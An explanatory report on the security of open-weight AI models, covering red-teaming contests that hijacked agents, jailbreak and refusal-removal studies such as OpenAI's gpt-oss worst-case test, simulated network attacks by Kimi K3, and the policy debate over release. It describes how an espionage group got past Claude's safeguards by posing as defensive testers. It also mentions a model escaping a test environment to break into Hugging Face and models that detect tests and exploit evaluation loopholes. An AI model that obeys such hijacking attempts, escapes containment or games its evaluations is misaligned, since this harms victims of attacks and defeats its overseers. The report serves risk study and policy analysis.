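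DeepSeek's poor result in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that publishing a model's weights makes it easy to hijack. How the developer trained the model probably matters more. But no leading model, open or closed, is immune. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. The models worked as tool-using, coding and computer-use agents, and at least one attack succeeded against each of them.

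Attacks succeeded far more often against some models in the contest than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer, so a company can't choose a secure agent by its coding score. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who gets past a well-defended closed model may therefore be able to reuse the attack on a less resistant open-weight one.

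The harness can limit the damage. An agent that needs permission to send email can't quietly send a password to a stranger. The provider of a finished product can set such limits for its customers, but people who build an agent from downloaded weights have to set their own.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests from their own users, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique in its 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects 95 to 100% of the time, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. The two sets of figures probably cover different requests, but DeepSeek's rate is more than 80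 percentage points higher in both.

GLM-5.2 did much better here too, at least when the request was openly malicious. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with attacks on computers, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose. Security researchers do the same work to test whether a flaw is serious, so training a model to refuse all of it would make the model less useful for defence. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

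CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. It tested only misuse through prompts, and someone who has the weights can also change the model.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

A closed developer has several chances to stop a malicious user. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious activity, and ban accounts. Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The table shows what happens to them when the weights are public:

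| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The user can't remove it | The host chooses which version to run | The user can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can run them | The host can run them | The user decides whether to have any |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can do both | The host can do both, but the user can switch hosts | The developer can do neither |
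| Withdrawing the model | The developer can end access | The host can end access to its own copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights. It works by changing the model's parameters, so further training can undo it. AISI calls it "often easily reversible" for anyone with access to the weights.

A closed developer that finds a weakness can fix it for all its customers at once, while an open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

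The middle column matters because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so an attacker may pay a company to host one. That company could notice the misuse, but no single company can cut off access to the model everywhere.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe giving the larger version extra training in biology and hacking, and training it to comply with unsafe requests. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

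Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost no unsafe prompts, and with some tuning it kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA. Wallace and colleagues point out that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A malicious user may therefore only need to download one of these.

Making gpt-oss better at hacking was much harder. After training on 264 practice challenges, it scored slightly higher on professional-level ones, but the improvement was within the margin of error. It remained behind OpenAI's closed o3. Without hints, no model in the comparison, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated networks.

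Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its results on them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for a well-funded attacker working in private, but repeated failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

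The extra training helped more in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and only one point above it on the other. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology covers models that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

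OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but the study was a tougher check than the usual one, which measures how often the released version refuses. The main doubt is that it may have understated how dangerous the model could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their harness simple, and that better ones might have produced a more dangerous model. But the comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because the researchers didn't give those models the same extra training.

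The study also gives reason to doubt that mild filtering of training data is enough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data was not reduced in this way.

Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of models could reach a dangerous level through steps that each look small.

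### Hacking by open-weight models in 2026

Less than a year after the gpt-oss study, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the tests, which the British and American institutes ran in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

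On average, K3 reached step 17 of the attack and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best publicly released closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high one. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that was built in deliberately. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

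K3 was further behind closed models at developing exploits. On a test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes tested those closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. The difference in the help a criminal could get may therefore be smaller than the difference in ability.

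Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, AISI put the cost of a full-length run on the simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older, but an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Those extra attempts would help only if V4 Pro sometimes got past the difficult steps.

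In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, then the highest-scoring open-weight model on its cyber index. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro that summer. The ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag had grown. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

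AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of six to seven months would give defenders until October or November, but AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

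### Misuse of open-weight and closed models

Criminals were using open-weight models by November 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are harnesses that security teams use to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one of them to compromise the European Commission in October.

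The NCSC does not say how many attackers used open-weight models and how many bought illegal access to closed ones. Its report is therefore good evidence that open-weight models contribute to these attacks, but not that they caused the rise. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most attackers would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models, because only the most capable states could do more.

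The attacks used known weaknesses, and the agency thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. They differed from earlier attacks in their speed, persistence and low cost. They were easy to detect because the agents tried so many things in quick succession, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that older open models, such as DeepSeek's, work well enough for many attackers, and that their safeguards "are easy to overcome". In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a person gave an agent very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such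 attacks, but its account fits the NCSC's. An attacker looking for badly maintained systems may not need the best model.

Other evidence suggests that skilled people still get the most out of these models. According to a Lawfare article, attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run an entire campaign, but such models do speed up experts' work. The article also describes a lone hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

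Some of the most detailed evidence of misuse concerns closed models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming that the work was defensive testing.

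Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, according to CyberScoop. Others involved scams, surveillance, influence operations and biology. Malicious users got in despite closed access, but Anthropic was able to cut them off, improve its safeguards and pass information to the authorities because it controlled access.

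These reports can't show whether people misuse closed models more than open-weight ones, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. When someone runs a model privately, the developer has no account to ban and no record to publish, so investigators have to rely on what the attacker leaves behind. The research group OALABS learned about the lone hacker's 14 targets from files on a compromised computer that the hacker had been using to launch attacks.

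## Arguments over releasing the weights of capable agents

In July 2026, supporters of open-weight models made their case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on the day it came out, including Nvidia and Palantir, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website three days after the letter appeared.

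The two sides disagree mainly about what a developer should have to show before it publishes a capable model. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Amodei says Anthropic has never called for a ban, and describes open-weight models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while many of the letter's backers sell access to open ones or want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

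### The case for release

Supporters argue that people who can download a model have more control over their data and depend less on a supplier. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they can't send to a closed-model company. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a developer of open models, says that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' AI interface use. Mozilla also points to needs that commercial suppliers have little reason to serve, such as those of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

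Most people who use the largest open-weight models still send their data to a hosting company, and they depend on the developer for the next version. But if one host drops a model, they can move to another host. Closed developers regularly retire old models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this also stops researchers from repeating earlier experiments.

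The signatories also expect competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower prices. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but chips and training methods also improved over that period, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues found the economic benefits largely undocumented in 2024, and doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, also found few studies of the economic effect.

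American officials allege that Chinese developers distilled American models and sold subsidised versions in Western markets. If so, today's prices would be a poor guide to future ones. But several companies can host the same weights, so customers don't have to rely on the developer's subsidy. Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

Supporters of release say researchers and defenders need models they can inspect and change. Kapoor and colleagues explain that some research on how models work requires the weights, and that some requires a model without the filters a closed service imposes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data, which developers seldom publish.

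A recent incident illustrates the argument that open weights help defenders. The Atlantic Council cites preliminary accounts that an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to investigate.

Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Kapoor and colleagues were more hopeful about software, where defenders can scan their own systems and fix them before anyone attacks. Both could be right, and if so, the argument that release helps defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

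Finally, supporters argue that withholding weights achieves little if closed models already provide most of the same ability. The signatories point out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" without outsiders noticing. The developer of a closed model can ban malicious users only if it can tell an attacker from a security engineer whose requests look the same.

### The case for restraint

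Advocates of restraint point out that released weights cannot be recalled, so developers have to find any dangerous abilities before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says this has become harder because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A published model becomes less dangerous with age where defenders fix the weaknesses it can find. But attackers in 2026 were still getting good results from older DeepSeek models against badly maintained systems.

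Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. According to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, thousands of models with their safety training removed are circulating freely.

Closed models' safeguards also fail. A Chinese espionage group got past Claude's, though Anthropic could at least ban the group's accounts. Open-weight safeguards may not always be weak. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that might make open-weight models safer, and wants such methods tested to see whether they work.

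The third reason for restraint is that agents turn knowledge into action, and can do so at scale. Much of the earlier debate was about information. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the facts a language model could give about dangerous pathogens were already on the internet, and cited two studies in which access to a model did not significantly help people find what they needed for an attack. That is less reassuring when an agent can break into a network by itself, as Kimi K3 did in one of ten simulated attacks. It is still somewhat reassuring in biology, where somebody has to do the laboratory work. Computing power limits how many copies of an agent an attacker can run, but the attacker can rent more.

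The lag gives defenders limited time to prepare, and releasing the weights of a stronger model shortens that time. Even a long lag helps a large software company much more than a hospital without a security team.

If only American developers withheld their weights, that wouldn't lengthen the lag either, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore argues that the United States should build safer open-weight models of its own. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledges that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest.

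### What a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, other software or a web search. Their test has six steps:

1. *Threat.* Name the harm, who would cause it, how, and with what resources.
2. *Existing risk.* Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. *Existing defences.* Establish what already prevents it.
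4. *Marginal risk.* Look for evidence that open models make it easier or get past those defences.
5. *New defences.* Ask how easily people could respond to the added risk.
6. *Uncertainty.* State the assumptions behind the answer.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because tools for this already existed and defenders could use them too. They judged that open models added considerable risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent. People could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, and there was no good way to stop them. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

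For hacking agents, the answer depends on how far the open-weight model trails and how well closed developers monitor theirs. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a small company's network and has one attempt. A closed model would succeed 60% of the time if nobody intervened, but its provider has a chance $m$ of stopping the criminal first. An open-weight model succeeds with probability $q$, and nobody is watching. If the criminal picks whichever is more likely to work, publishing the open-weight model adds

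$$\max\bigl(0,\;q-0.6(1-m)\bigr)$$

to the chance of success. The table compares an open-weight model that trails, with $q$ at 10%, and one that matches the closed model, with $q$ at 60%. The 10% and 60% are roughly the results of Kimi K3 and a leading closed model on the simulated network.

| Chance that the provider stops the criminal | Success with the closed model | Added by a trailing open-weight model | Added by a matching open-weight model |
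|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | nothing | nothing |
| 50% | 30% | nothing | 30 points |
| 90% | 6% | 4 points | 54 points |

The trailing model adds risk only if the provider stops more than five in six criminals, while the matching model adds risk if the provider stops any, and adds more as monitoring improves. Nobody has published a reliable figure for $m$, so people who disagree about whether monitoring works will disagree about the risk of release.

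The calculation doesn't include repeated attempts. Including them would make the open-weight models look worse, because each attempt on a closed service gives the provider another chance to notice.

An open-weight model can match closed models in one skill and trail them in another. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the command-line test, against 88.8 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, though developers supplied most of the scores in that comparison. K3 was much further behind at developing exploits. Assessing its release therefore requires comparing it with closed models on the particular threat, because a general index could overstate or understate the gap.

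Part of the comparison is also out of date and needs redoing. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users automating the search for flaws with open models, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By late 2026, British officials were reporting attackers who used cheap open models.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a new evaluation, and reserves the most intensive scrutiny for releases more capable than the best closed models. That threshold may be too high, since an open model that only matches closed models can still add a lot of risk if monitoring prevents misuse of those models.

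Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known dangers and provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

### What governments did

The US government encouraged open models in 2025. In the Action Plan, the White House left the decision to publish weights to developers and promised a "supportive environment". It proposed making large-scale computing easier for startups and academics to buy, and asked officials to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

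Some Trump administration officials tried to restrict Chinese AI models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans.

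The idea came back after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), although OpenAI later signed the open letter.

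A ban would also have been hard to define. The Atlantic Council asked how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved. Brookings warned of retaliation and weaker incentives to innovate. Amodei argued that a ban on business use would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

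The administration backed off for now. In August it gave AI companies a framework for voluntary testing before release. The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and initially leaves out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials may review open-weight models later if their abilities jump. Leaving them out makes some sense while they trail closed models at hacking, but it exempts the models whose developers can't correct a mistake after release.

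*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not blacklisted any developer over the distillation allegations, and was relying more on supporting American open models and limiting government purchases. In November the government was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

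The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, can skip some of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

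The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, the leading open-weight agents of 2025, each used less than half that by Epoch AI's estimates, so the presumption would not have covered them. The European Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

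China supports open release. Its AI action plan, published within days of the American one in July 2025, also featured open-source AI prominently, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025). After reports of a possible American ban on Chinese AI models, Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times attributed it to American fear of losing a technological monopoly (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

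### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Closed developers could publish how often they detect malicious users and how far those users get before they are caught. Researchers could give attackers and defenders the same model and measure which side gains more, separately for software and biology. Economists could compare prices in markets with and without open-weight competitors.

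Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One is over who should decide what a model may do. A closed developer sets the limits for all its customers, while open models let many people set them, which Kapoor and colleagues count as a benefit. Someone who thinks a few accountable companies should hold that power will consider this a drawback. Another disagreement is over national advantage. The White House wants the world's leading open models to be "founded on American values", which is no benefit to a government that wants to depend on neither American nor Chinese companies.

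The two sides also disagree about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to delay a useful one. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which means accepting that an irreversible release may cause some harm before protections are in place. Amodei wants testing before release, which would delay useful models and cost their developers money, although he would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. How strict those tests should be depends partly on how much risk of a rare catastrophe people will accept in return for cheaper and more independent AI.
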